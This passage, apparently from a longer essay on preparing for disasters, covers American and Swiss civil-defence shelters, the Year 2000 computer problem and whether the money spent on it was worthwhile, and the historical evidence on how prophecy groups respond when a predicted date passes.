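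People would still need shelter after the second day. Someone who came out at hour 49 and lived in the open until the end of the second week would receive another 730 roentgens. Driving two hours to cleaner ground at hour 49 instead would add less than 20. It could therefore make sense to leave after two days if a radio announcer could say which way to go, and to stay in shelter for two weeks if nobody knew.

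### Blast, fire and food

The example applies only to people who survive the explosion. Sullivan and colleagues estimated that the blast and heat from a one-megaton bomb would reach about seven miles. According to Klara's *Nuclear Fallout Shelters Were Never Going to Work* (2017), two-thirds of American public shelters were near likely targets. A basement there might shield its occupants from radiation but then collapse or fill with smoke. Thomas liked to quote the mayor of Hamburg, who had concluded from the bombing of his city that people were safer outdoors than in shelters.

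Many shelters were also in poor condition. Klara describes leaking water drums and basements that never received any supplies. A woman in Harlem told a reporter in 1963 that the rats in her shelter were as big as dogs and that she would rather run.

Food was a harder problem. The government planned for about two weeks in a shelter, but the Gaither panel had said survivors would need six to twelve months of essential goods. Most of these stocks never existed. Scientists still dispute how far smoke from burning cities would cool the climate and ruin harvests.

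By 1979 the Soviets had thousands of warheads. Bardyl Tirana, who then ran American civil defence, expected a large attack to kill about 140 million people and leave 80 million alive "by accident". Yoshpe quotes his estimate that thirty years of work might add six to eight million survivors, mainly because people had learned how to protect themselves from fallout. Yoshpe's annual figures for those thirty years add up to about $2.5 billion. If Tirana was right and the chance of such a war was one in ten, that is between $3,000 and $4,000 per expected life saved. This would be very good value, provided that the survivors could find food.

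### Leaving before the attack

Blast shelters for people near targets would have cost about $300 a person, and Congress was unwilling to pay for them. In 1975 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, ordered plans for crisis relocation, moving people out of cities during a confrontation, before any bombs fell. Sullivan and colleagues reported an official estimate that a complete system could keep about 80% of Americans alive through a heavy attack in the mid-1980s.

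That figure depended on having several days to a week to carry out the plan. The evacuees would also need fallout protection when they arrived. They could pile earth against existing buildings, using 70 to 100 buckets per person, unless the ground was frozen. Officials asked some four dozen families to build simple shelters, and the families did so in a day or two. Paper plans without supporting radios, trained staff and exercises would save only about half as many lives as the full system.

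In 1982 the Reagan administration asked Congress for $252 million for civil defence, the first instalment of a seven-year, $4.2 billion programme. Around the same time a Pentagon official, T. K. Jones, told people to dig a hole, cover it with doors and pile dirt on top. "If there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it," he said. A House committee said it did not believe crisis relocation would work, and Congress cut the request by about 40%.

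Evacuation plans still on file in June 1990 would have sent 45,400 people from Fairfax County, near Washington, to Greenbrier County in West Virginia, a five-hour drive away. They would have more than doubled Greenbrier's population, and nobody had set aside food or shelter for them. A secret bunker for members of Congress lay under a hotel in the same county.

The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In October 1994 Congress repealed the Civil Defense Act and moved what was left of it into the general law on disaster relief.

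### Did preparation make war more likely?

Critics said that shelters would lull people into accepting nuclear war, but the public was not easily reassured. In January 1962, a bank teller told *Life* magazine that an attack would mean many bombs and that "we'd die in those shelters."

Publicity about shelters may have turned people against nuclear policy. *Unintended Protection Factor*, a master's thesis (Heibel 2023), argues that official pamphlets, seminars and design competitions taught Americans what fallout was, and that many then asked why their government was making more of it by testing bombs. The thesis relies mainly on government records and Chicago-area newspapers. These can show that people learned about fallout and lost trust, but it is hard to tell from them how much of this was due to shelter publicity and how much to scientists' warnings about radioactive milk in the same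 years.

Critics also objected that leaders who thought their people could survive would take more risks. Supporters of shelters were partly responsible for this objection. RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) listed more freedom of action in foreign policy among the possible benefits. Kennedy's description of civil defence as insurance avoided the problem, but President Carter's policy of 1978 again treated civil defence as part of deterrence. No president had a programme strong enough to make nuclear war look bearable, so the American record is little evidence of how a leader with good shelters would act.

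There is better evidence that civil defence can worry a rival, although it comes from the Soviet programme. The CIA estimated that matching that programme would cost the United States about $3 billion a year, when it was spending about $170 million. Weinstein (1983), in *The Strategic Implications of Civil Defense*, doubted that the Soviets had gained much from it. Their plans required some 17 million city-dwellers to walk thirty miles and then build their own shelters. Even so, the programme alarmed Americans. Schlesinger wanted crisis relocation partly so that the United States could respond if the Soviets emptied their cities to intimidate it.

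Evacuating cities is more likely to provoke an enemy than stocking basement shelters, because it can look like the last step before an attack. In 1966 a group including Steuart Pittman, Kennedy's former civil-defence chief, warned President Johnson that measures held back until a crisis might by then be "too provocative or too alarming" to use. Weinstein still favoured modest evacuation plans, since frightened people would leave the cities anyway and the government could at least reduce the chaos.

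### Judging a plan that nobody had to use

No attack came, so nobody knows how many people these plans would have saved, but people could check much about them at the time. Physicists had measured how fallout decays. In 1953 and 1955 the government exploded bombs near mannequins in furnished houses in Nevada, and the mannequins in shelters survived. Anyone could compare a map of the shelters with a list of likely targets, or count the water drums. On this evidence, telling people to go to a basement was sound advice, and a small programme to make basements more useful was worth its cost. The plans that needed a week's warning were the weakest, because no one could promise even a day's.

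### Switzerland

Switzerland built the kind of shelter system the Gaither panel had wanted for the United States. From the 1960s, Swiss law required anyone building a new house to include a shelter or pay towards a public one. Most shelters are reinforced basements with a thick door and an air filter, and families use them to store wine and skis. The country now has about nine million shelter places, roughly one for each resident, although some districts have too few.

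The Swiss law spread the cost over decades, and largely over people who were already paying for a building, so no government had to persuade voters in a single year that war was near. Because Switzerland was neutral, it also had more reason than New York to expect fallout from bombs that landed elsewhere rather than a direct hit.

The Sonnenberg motorway tunnel in Lucerne was supposed to shelter 20,000 people behind enormous blast doors. In a 1987 exercise, the authorities could not close one of the doors properly. They later reduced the shelter's capacity to 2,000.

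By 2011 many Swiss politicians thought the building rule was out of date, and the lower house of parliament voted in March to drop it. Days later the Fukushima nuclear accident began in Japan, and parliament kept the rule. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, people rushed to ask where their shelter was. In 2024 the government set out plans to modernise old protective facilities at a cost of about 220 million francs.

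### From fallout to floods

American civil defence lasted until 1994 partly because local officials also used its sirens and emergency radios for the storms and floods they dealt with every year. From 1972 federal policy formally encouraged this "dual use". Blanchard complains that many local directors then lost interest in preparing for nuclear attack altogether. Budget officials made a similar complaint in 1975 and tried to cut the programme by half.

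In 1979 President Carter merged civil defence with other emergency offices to form the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). By 1984 FEMA was asking towns to prepare for all hazards together, from tornadoes to nuclear war, because they all require warnings, communications, medical care and somewhere for people to go. Unlike a store of radiation meters, these preparations were useful in many kinds of disaster. But a town could become good at handling hurricanes and remain unprepared for fallout.

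Official American advice for a nuclear explosion is now to get inside the nearest solid building, go to the basement or the middle, and stay there for at least 24 hours unless the authorities say otherwise. Federal planners developed this advice around 2010 for a single terrorist bomb, after which help could come from outside the damaged area. The fallout example supports it, because someone in the open would receive about 87% of the two-day dose in the first 24 hours.

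European governments returned to civil defence after Russia invaded Ukraine. In November 2024 Sweden began sending a booklet on surviving a crisis or war to more than five million households. In March 2025 the European Commission urged people to keep 72 hours of supplies, which would be just as useful in a long power cut. Norway's government proposed restoring a requirement for shelters in large new buildings, which the country had dropped in 1998. Poland passed a civil-protection law that, from 2026, requires many new buildings to include space for shelter.

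Germany had about 580 public shelters left in 2025, with room for roughly 480,000 of its 84 million people. Its civil-protection office proposed looking for existing places that could serve as shelters, such as tunnels, underground stations and car parks. Kennedy's officials had taken the same approach in 1961.

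## Preparing for the Year 2000 computer problem

Unlike civil-defence planners, the people who prepared computers for the year 2000 saw their work tested, at midnight on 31 December 1999. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared they would fail when 99 became 00. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem, known as Y2K or the millennium bug. Very little went wrong, even in places that had prepared much less. Experts still disagree about whether the repairs averted a disaster or wasted most of the money.

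### The fault

To work out in 1999 the age of someone born in 1950, a program with two-digit years subtracted 50 from 99 and got 49, the right answer. In 2000 it would subtract 50 from 00:

00 − 50 = −50

The historian Zachary Loeb (2026) gives this example in *New Initials, Old Issues* and explains that it was hard to predict what a given system would do next. It might keep working normally, spread the wrong age into other records, or crash.

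Two-digit years also caused errors in programs that compared dates. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) repeats a story that the British retailer Marks & Spencer turned away a delivery of tinned meat in the late 1980s because its stock-control software had read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. In 1992 a school in Winona, Minnesota, invited 104-year-old Mary Bandar to join an infant class because her record gave her year of birth as 88.

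Programmers in the 1960s had good reason to write years with two digits. They often kept each record on a punched card with room for 80 characters, and computer memory was very expensive. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs himself and had been proud of the space he saved. It had never occurred to him that anyone would still be using them decades later. A federal standard of 1968 and a national one of 1971 allowed either two-digit or four-digit years for exchanging data, but two digits became the habit and remained so after punched cards fell out of use.

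The computer scientist Robert Bemer published the first known warning in 1971, advising "extreme caution" to people who shortened the year. In 1979 he added that programs might fail in 2000. Few people acted on his warnings. In *The Millennium Bug* (1999), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson recalls working in 1986 at a bank that was installing accounting software with two-digit years. His boss warned that the software would start to fail in 1999, beginning with 180-day deposits. Senior managers replied that the board had already approved the plan. His boss resigned, and the bank eventually spent a fortune on repairs.

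### Two ways to repair a date

The complete repair was to store all four digits, which meant changing the stored dates and every program that used them. A cheaper method, called windowing, left the stored dates alone and added a rule for guessing the century. In the version that The Conversation describes, a program read 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050, and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999. In 2000 it would then give the right age for someone born in 1951:

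2000 − 1951 = 49

Programmers had to choose the dividing year to suit their data, because this window would have turned a birth in 1950 into one in 2050. Two programs with different dividing years could also misread each other's dates. Windowing only postpones the fault, because any program that still uses this window in 2051 will treat the year as 1951.

Embedded systems, the chips inside equipment such as lifts, pumps and factory controllers, were harder to deal with. Engineers had to find the chips that handled dates wrongly, and then often had to replace the hardware. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates at all. Only 4% of those, or about three, had a fault.

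### Audits, deadlines and a shared warning centre

Serious work began late. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan urged President Clinton to act in July 1996, and in February 1998 Clinton set up a council under John Koskinen to coordinate the American effort. In the private sector, most audit firms had told clients by 1997 that they could not approve accounts without proof that the clients' critical systems would keep working.

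A typical organisation listed its systems, picked out the "mission-critical" ones it could not do without, repaired those first and tested them by setting the clocks forward. When Chrysler ran this test at a Michigan assembly plant in 1997, the security system locked up and nobody could get in or out. The time clocks also stopped working, so the company could not have paid its staff. The Office of Management and Budget tracked repairs and testing across the federal government. Agencies had 79% of their critical systems ready in February 1999. By mid-December the figure was 99.9%, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999).

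Companies had good reason not to share their test results, since a mistaken assurance could get them sued. In October 1998, Congress passed a law that limited their liability for information they shared in good faith. A second law, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits over the bug. Firms and trade associations then posted test results online, so engineers elsewhere could look up a device instead of testing it again.

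Nobody could be sure of having found every date error, so organisations also planned for failures. Some prepared to run equipment by hand, and Hewlett-Packard bought 60 satellite telephones in case the ordinary network went down. On New Year's Eve, emergency managers in all 50 states were on duty and in direct contact with federal officials.

The most frightening possibility involved nuclear weapons. In 1993 an American missile-warning system malfunctioned when testers set its clocks forward to 2000, according to EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"*. A computer fault could not launch a missile without human action, but officers with a faulty warning system might think an attack had begun and fire back. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) describes how the United States and Russia set up a shared command centre in Colorado to prevent such a misunderstanding. They also fixed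 the date fault in the hotlines between the White House and the Kremlin. This was a robust action, since both countries had reason to avoid a false alarm at any time.

### What it cost

Cost estimates vary widely because organisations followed no common accounting rules. Many counted their lines of program code and allowed a dollar for each. Most of the figures below come from *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem.

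| Who spent it | Estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.5 billion | Senate committee |
| All US government and business | $100 billion | US Commerce Department |
| United States | $134 billion | International Data Corporation |
| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner Group |
| Private organisations worldwide | $200 billion | International Y2K Cooperation Center |
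| World | $320 billion | International Data Corporation |
| World | $500 billion | A *Newsweek* journalist |

Some of this money bought new computers that organisations would have needed within a few years anyway, so the bug itself cost less than the totals. Many organisations also made their first complete list of the systems they owned, and some found they could scrap duplicates instead of repairing them.

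### What failed

The Senate committee collected reports of hundreds of faults, though it could not confirm each one. A ground station for American intelligence satellites failed shortly after midnight Greenwich time. Bill Goodwin writes in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* that the satellites were out of action for hours. A nuclear power station in Ukraine had to cut its output by 45%, and a failed boiler pump left 8,900 people in the Russian Far East without heat. In the United States, $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late. A video shop tried to charge a customer $91,250 for a tape that appeared to be a century overdue.

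The worst known harm occurred at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England. It screened pregnant women for the risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, which rises with the mother's age, and its unrepaired software calculated their ages wrongly. According to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, the hospital told about 150 high-risk women that they were at low risk between 4 January and 24 May 2000. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions. One woman was told that her odds were 1 in 1,320 when they were 1 in 80 (Liability Risk and Insurance's *Down's syndrome risks*). Staff noticed that the results looked odd but assumed they were seeing a different mix of women than usual.

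### The countries that did little

A quiet New Year in the United States could not show whether the repairs had been necessary. This is the prevention paradox again, but in this case the need for repairs could be tested, because some countries had prepared much less. Italy's national committee on the problem first met in February 1999, and its head thought that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Russia could afford few repairs. Anderson noticed that British companies were spending hundreds of millions of pounds while their South Korean counterparts, with similar equipment, were doing nothing, and he concluded that they could not both be right.

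Expecting trouble, the US State Department let embassy staff leave Russia and Ukraine, and a British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks. But Italy's reported faults were mostly minor, such as errors in court computers and problems in about 20 small towns. South Korea had failures in hospital equipment and an apartment building's heating. Small businesses everywhere, many of which had done nothing to prepare, reopened in January with few problems.

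The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) concluded from this in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money was wasted. In newspaper articles in 1999, he had argued for "fix on failure", leaving a system alone until it goes wrong and then repairing it. He made an exception for a few systems that had to run without a break, such as those that navigate aircraft. With other systems, he argued, people were already used to unreliable software, and dangerous equipment had independent safeguards, such as level crossing barriers that drop shut if the power fails.

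Quiggin's best evidence was that nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999. Accounting programs already had to process dates in 2000, and many organisations, including some that were badly prepared, had begun their 2000 financial year. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would happen in 1999. Quiggin's best estimate was therefore that no critical system would fail in 2000 either.

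This was good evidence, though a little weaker than he suggests. Suppose 20 critical failures were coming and each had a 35% chance of happening in 1999. The chance of getting through that year without one would be 0.65²⁰, or about 1 in 5,500. If only four were coming, it would be 0.65⁴, or about 18%. So a quiet 1999 made a wave of disasters very unlikely but didn't rule out a few. Gartner also expected failures of embedded systems to cluster around midnight on 31 December, so the earlier months were weaker evidence about those.

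Tests settled much of the question about embedded systems before the deadline. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts had predicted that 2–3% of embedded chips would fail, but by the last quarter of 1999, test results pointed to 0.001%. For the world's roughly 7 billion embedded systems, this lowered the forecast from at least 140 million failures to about 70,000.

Anderson found similar evidence at Cambridge University, whose hundred or so departments and colleges resembled a collection of small and medium-sized businesses. In July 1998 he had estimated the chance of serious national disruption at about 5%. He published the results of the university's survey on 11 December 1999, three weeks before anyone knew the outcome. Some equipment had needed new software or replacement, but no fault found so far would have seriously harmed the university even if staff had ignored it until January. He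 concluded that the average small-business owner, who was doing nothing about the problem, was acting quite rationally.

### What the defenders replied

Defenders of the spending pointed out that many countries had fewer computers that could fail. John Hamre, the US deputy defence secretary, admitted that Pentagon analysts may have wrongly assumed that other countries did business the way Americans did, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a news report reprinted by the Cult Education Institute. Having fewer computers justifies lower spending per person in a poor country than in the United States, but it does not explain Italy, where computers were widespread. Quiggin adds that countries with older machines should have suffered more. Even after the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations, adjusted for the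 number of automated systems in each country, its spending index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria.

Late starters also benefited from other people's work. A software company could repair a program once and send the correction to customers everywhere. Motorola helped its Asian suppliers find faults, and Shell ran technical seminars abroad. These shared benefits are a good justification for what software makers spent on their products, and for what the first engineers spent on learning which devices were safe. They are a much weaker justification for checking every device again after others had published their results. Banks and pension offices still had to repair programs they had written for themselves, because a shared correction could not fix those. Quiggin asks why Australia did not wait and copy the late starters, as Italy had. This is a fair question for Australia, but somebody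 had to do the early work that late starters relied on.

Some countries had prepared more than outsiders realized. Critics often put Italy's spending at £1.6 million, but Goodwin reports that this covered only the running costs of the government's coordination office and left out billions spent by departments and businesses. According to Umpleby, when Italy's coordinator began calling the main utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies had been working with them, and apparently nobody had told the government. In Russia, operators ran some power stations by hand, and elsewhere people set computer clocks back to an earlier year. The Senate committee also thought outsiders had underestimated how much repair work other countries did in the last two months of 1999.

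If the late starters did repair their critical systems, their good results are not evidence that the repairs were unnecessary. But they made them quickly and cheaply, which makes the early starters' spending look high. In 1996 experts put the cost of repair at $1–2 per line of code and expected it to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, better automatic tools cut the cost to a few pennies per line. In hindsight, managers who started in 1996 paid too much, but they had been told that waiting would cost more. The tools might also have come later if nobody had been buying them.

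Many small firms got by without any of this help. The President's Council explained in its final report that businesses rarely report faults they can fix quickly. In surveys taken before the New Year, over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, and the public had noticed almost none of them. The council meant this as a defence of its record, but Quiggin points out that it describes companies fixing faults only after they occurred, and doing so successfully. Most small businesses seem to have gained little from the campaigns urging them to prepare, since a shop owner whose invoices come out wrong can write them by hand for a week.

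A supermarket chain cannot wait until its systems fail to fix them. Bob Hammersley, a manager at Sainsbury's, said its tills and much of its supply chain would have stopped without repairs. Fixing on failure also requires somebody to notice the failure, and in Sheffield nobody noticed one for over four months. Advance repairs were therefore most needed for systems that could do serious harm before anyone could step in, including some that looked ordinary.

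Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, compared Y2K spending in *Y2K aftermath* to fire insurance, which people don't regret buying just because their house didn't burn down. The comparison is a reasonable defense of the decision to prepare, since experts in 1997 could not say how far the damage might spread. It doesn't justify the amount spent, however, and Guenier conceded that companies had perhaps spent too much.

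Quiggin also explains why so few people asked. A manager who proposed waiting would get little credit for the money saved and might face blame or a lawsuit if anything broke. A manager who repaired everything could credit the repairs for a quiet New Year, so the prevention paradox protected anyone who overspent.

Hardly anyone checked afterwards whether the money had been well spent. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion and produced a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits. The US Senate committee judged the American effort justified because the threat was real and the risks of doing nothing were too dire, but it had spent nearly two years urging people to make that effort. *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, a column in Communications of the ACM, suggested that 99% of the repair money was probably well spent, but gave no figures to support this. Nobody seems to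 have worked out how much of the $100 billion went on critical systems, so the size of the waste remains unknown. In *Y2K*, replying to readers twenty-five years later, Quiggin agreed that the repairs had been a success for programmers in large organisations with critical systems, but complained that the same approach had wasted other people's time and money, down to checking whether microwave ovens were ready.

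### Preparing for collapse

A minority expected power cuts, bank failures and food shortages to set one another off until society broke down. They called this TEOTWAWKI, "the end of the world as we know it". The best known of them was Gary North, an American writer who wanted society to live under biblical law and whose website collected alarming news about the bug. Quiggin notes that many of them expected the collapse to clear the way for a better and simpler society, a hope similar to that of the Münster Anabaptists and the Millerites. Unlike Miller, who had taken his date from the Book of Daniel, North based his on a fault that engineers could demonstrate.

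Some of the pessimists had more conventional credentials. Edward Yourdon, a respected software engineer, wrote *Time Bomb 2000* (1998) with his daughter Jennifer, advising households on how to cope with disruptions that might last from a few days to ten years. He moved from New York to New Mexico. Ed Yardeni, an investment bank economist, put the chance of a worldwide recession at 70%, according to LA Weekly. He had no apparent background in software, but software experts could be just as gloomy. The Communications of the ACM columnist suggested that this was because clients call in a famous consultant only when a project is in serious trouble, so after some years the consultant comes to expect failure everywhere.

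The Joseph Project 2000, a Christian network, urged congregations to be ready to help their neighbours. It was named after the biblical Joseph, who stored grain in Egypt before a famine. Bill Merrell, an official of the Southern Baptist Convention, recommended "Preparation, not panic" and told Baptist Press that Christians would be imprudent not to prepare for "dislocations of some magnitude".

The public was worried at first, but by the end few people expected a catastrophe. In a Time/CNN poll about a year before the date, 59% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned, Newsday reports. By December 1999, only 2% of Americans with an opinion expected serious, widespread disruption, and 63% expected little or no economic damage, according to Ipsos (1999). Expectations of serious disruption were more common in several less prepared countries, including urban Russia (16%) and Turkey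 (25%).

American officials told households to prepare as they would for a winter storm, with about three days of food and water. In Britain a government agency, Action 2000, suggested storing enough for a few weeks, but government press officers quickly contradicted it. Officials feared that panic could do more damage than the bug, by emptying shops and banks. Umpleby points out that once a government had said it wanted to prevent panic, people had less reason to believe its reassurances. Koskinen tried to persuade people by example, spending the last hours of 1999 on a flight to New York with a handful of reporters (Francine Uenuma, 2019).

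No general panic followed. American food and drug sales rose well above normal at the end of the year, and at least one bank worldwide ran out of cash and closed for a day. Families could eat the extra tinned food they had bought, and three days of supplies are worth having in any winter. Moving to the countryside or changing career was harder to undo. Even Anderson, who was sceptical of the wilder predictions, had bought a secluded house with a wood stove and a well in 1996, partly in case of unrest.

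Some disappointed believers sent death threats to computer experts in January 2000. North continued to write, mainly about economics, until he died in 2022, and Yourdon continued to write about software until he died in 2016.

### What the doomsday talk hid

Loeb thinks people laugh at the predictions of the end of the world but forget the more important part, that the repairs revealed how much of daily life had come to depend on computers most people never saw. Even someone who had never touched a computer relied on programs that ran the power grid and paid out pensions. Officials understood this at the time. In May 1998 Clinton signed a directive on protecting essential services, which warned that linking and automating them was creating "new vulnerabilities".

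Loeb makes the same argument about AI. Politicians and technology executives talk about AI wiping out humanity or watching everyone, while companies are building it into banking, telecommunications, and oil and gas to save time and money, which is also why programmers dropped two digits from the year. He asks which of today's harmless-looking technical standards will cause trouble in thirty years, and whether people who refuse to use AI will end up relying on it anyway.

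Loeb himself says that the year 2000 can't show whether AI will end the world, so his argument gives no reason to dismiss the larger fears. But it does identify a danger that would matter even if those fears were groundless. A small existing example of the kind of standard he has in mind is the way many older Unix systems store the time, as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in a field that will run out of room in January 2038.

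It is less clear that talk of doomsday got in the way. Bemer gave the kind of sober warning Loeb wants more of, and hardly anyone acted on it for more than twenty years. Anderson's boss gave a similar warning and lost the argument. In a reply to Quiggin's later article, an engineer who worked on medical laboratory software in the late 1990s thought the public panic had probably been necessary to get the money for repairs.

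## What believers do when a predicted date passes

A popular idea in psychology holds that when a prediction fails, believers become more convinced and look for converts. If so, Gary North should have become surer than ever that society would collapse, and started seeking converts, when January 2000 passed quietly. People often repeat this idea about believers in doom, and critics can easily use it against anyone who revises a forecast about AI. It comes largely from one book, about a small group in a Chicago suburb who were waiting for a flying saucer.

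### Dorothy Martin's flood

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, thought that beings from space guided her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she believed they had warned her that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her chief followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Charles lost his job that December for promoting Martin's teachings too aggressively.

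Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, three psychologists at the University of Minnesota, learned of the prophecy from a newspaper. They and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe. The psychologists wanted to test Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. If a man has given up his career for a prophecy and it fails, dropping the belief means accepting that he gave up his career for nothing. He may prefer to explain the failure away. That is easier among other believers, and each new convert makes the explanation seem more likely, so he starts recruiting.

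Festinger and his colleagues expected this only when five conditions were met. The believer had to be deeply convinced, have taken a step that was hard to undo, and have the support of other believers. The prophecy had to be specific enough to fail, and the believer had to see that it had failed.

On 20 December Martin's followers gathered at her house. They had practised a password and removed the metal from their clothes. She sent them into the back yard more than once to meet a saucer, but none came. Early the next morning she wrote down a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The members, who had been turning most reporters away, now contacted the press themselves and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve, hoping the aliens would come late.

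*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) uses the group's new interest in publicity as its main evidence that the failed prediction had turned secretive believers into missionaries. It applies the same explanation to the Millerites and hints that it also fits the early Christians, who had seen their Messiah executed.

### What the researchers wrote in private

Thomas Kelly compared *When Prophecy Fails* with research notes from Festinger's papers, which a University of Michigan library had recently unsealed. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), he concludes that the book's central claims are false and that Festinger and his coauthors knew it.

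Martin's group had been recruiting for months. In the spring of 1954, according to the messages she wrote down, the aliens told her to look for followers and spread the news. That August, Laughead sent the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. Festinger and his colleagues wrote that apparently none of them printed it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* did in September, and it also announced a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings.

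The psychologists also described similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December a man who had come to sell cemetery plots got more than an hour's explanation of the prophecy, and they placed this in a period of little recruiting. On 18 December an Air Force sergeant got an hour and a half, and they cited this as an example of how hard the group was working for converts. The saucers had already failed to arrive once by then, so Festinger could have replied that the increase in recruiting had begun. Some of the notes that Kelly quotes, including one about Martin handing callers over to "lieutenants", also date from 18 and 19 December, so they don't count clearly against the theory. The magazine and the planned book do, because they came months earlier.

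The researchers took part in the group as well as observing it. Riecken became "Brother Henry", and Martin told him he was "the favorite son of the Most God". When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked her first attempt to explain it and walked out of the house. Laughead followed him and gave a long speech about faith, saying "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken took this as confirmation of Festinger's theory. He then went back in and declared that his doubts were gone, and Martin brightened up and began writing the message about the cancelled flood. Martin is the book's best example of a believer rescuing a failed prophecy, but she wrote that message just after Riecken, one of the book's authors, had humiliated and then reassured her.

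One of the paid observers, Elizabeth Williams, invented a dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood, and Martin took it as independent confirmation. Williams also faked messages from space. When a psychologist came to the Laugheads' home because a relative was worried about the children, Williams told her to stop investigating. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group's members.

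The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected anyone to collect her physically. She later taught as Sister Thedra, and her followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, which contain no defence of the prediction or of the message that cancelled it. Festinger and his colleagues blamed outsiders for the collapse, since Martin had fled under threat of confinement in a mental hospital and the Laugheads were fighting for custody of their children. These troubles surely hurried the break-up, but they don't explain why Martin never tried to interest her later students in the prophecy, even though they were ready to believe her.

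Festinger also changed his account of the group. In the 1956 book, only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, were heavily committed, and several people drifted away as the deadlines passed. A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, he described a group of 25 to 30 people who believed completely.

### Objections to Kelly

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting was a bit narrow, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. Kelly answers this kind of argument in his article by saying that Festinger and his colleagues expected the Millerites to give up their sect, not Christianity. By the same standard, he argues, a lasting interest in aliens doesn't count as faith in Martin's flood. That seems fair, but what Martin and Laughead told the magazine in 1955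 fell short of a confession. Laughead reinterpreted the prophecy, suggesting that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted".

Other scholars think critics have tested the wrong claim. Jon Stone complained in *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) that critics had come to judge the whole theory by whether believers recruited more people. The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), point out that Festinger never claimed belief would always intensify or that the effect would last. They cite an experiment in which Christians read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God. Those who accepted the article as true came to believe more strongly in his divinity.

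The Harmon-Joneses add that thousands of experiments have tested dissonance in other ways, with mostly favourable results. A large replication in 2024 had mixed results. People who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the essay's position, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that they would move further if they felt free to refuse the task, but they didn't. The Harmon-Joneses attribute this to the study's design, because even the people given little choice thought they had a fair amount of it.

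Cognitive dissonance may well be real, even though the saucer group is a poor example of it. But if the theory is consistent with belief growing for a few days and then disappearing, it doesn't support the claim that believers in doom always hold on to their beliefs when their predictions fail.

### Do the groups survive?

Forty years before Kelly's article, J. Gordon Melton, a historian of American religion, wanted to discard the claim about recruiting. In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), he noted that nobody had replicated it and that Martin's group had sought press attention before the date as well as after it. But he thought groups usually survived, because their members had a whole religion and a set of friends to fall back on. They would gather, pray and encourage one another, then decide that the event had happened invisibly. The best-known case is the Adventists who concluded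 that in 1844 Christ had entered a sanctuary in heaven instead of returning to earth.

Melton also describes the followers of Joanna Southcott, an English prophet who announced in 1814, aged 64, that she would give birth to a divine child called Shiloh. Several doctors confirmed the pregnancy. No baby came, and she died soon afterwards. A disciple named George Turner then explained that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven, which nobody could disprove, and most of her followers stayed. But Turner made the mistake of predicting that the child would return in 1820. When that prediction also failed, he lost credibility to a rival who set no date.

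A group of American Pentecostals behaved much as Melton would expect. They thought a nuclear war was imminent, and on 4 July about 135 of them went into fallout shelters and stayed for 42 days. When they came out, their leader asked, "Did you have victory?" and they answered that they had. They decided that God had been testing them and using them to warn the world. The psychologists Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden, who published a study of the group in 1962, found no increase in recruiting, although reporters were present throughout. Kelly counts this as a failure of conviction as well as of recruiting, but in Melton's account the members left the shelters saying their faith was stronger. They said so within hours of coming out, which is weak evidence of what they believed a year later.

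The sociologist Lorne Dawson reviewed the subject again in 1999. He warned against relying on Martin's group as evidence, because so many of its members were undercover researchers, but still concluded that "many groups will survive the failure of prophecy".

Kelly rejects this in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2023), arguing that the evidence suffers from survivorship bias because scholars mostly find the groups that lasted. The effect could be large. If 80 out of 100 groups dissolved after their predicted dates passed, a scholar arriving twenty years later could find all 20 survivors, because they would have addresses and newsletters, but might hear of only four of the others. The resulting study of 24 groups would show a survival rate of 83%, when the true figure is 20%.

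Kelly then rechecked the cases. Melton and Dawson had both counted Martin's group as a survivor. Of the five survivors Melton named, Kelly found that two had fallen apart immediately and one had lost a great many members, while nobody could establish what became of another. One group Dawson counted as a survivor, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics in Canada, was already defunct according to the source he used. Kelly concludes that a failed prophecy most often ends the group.

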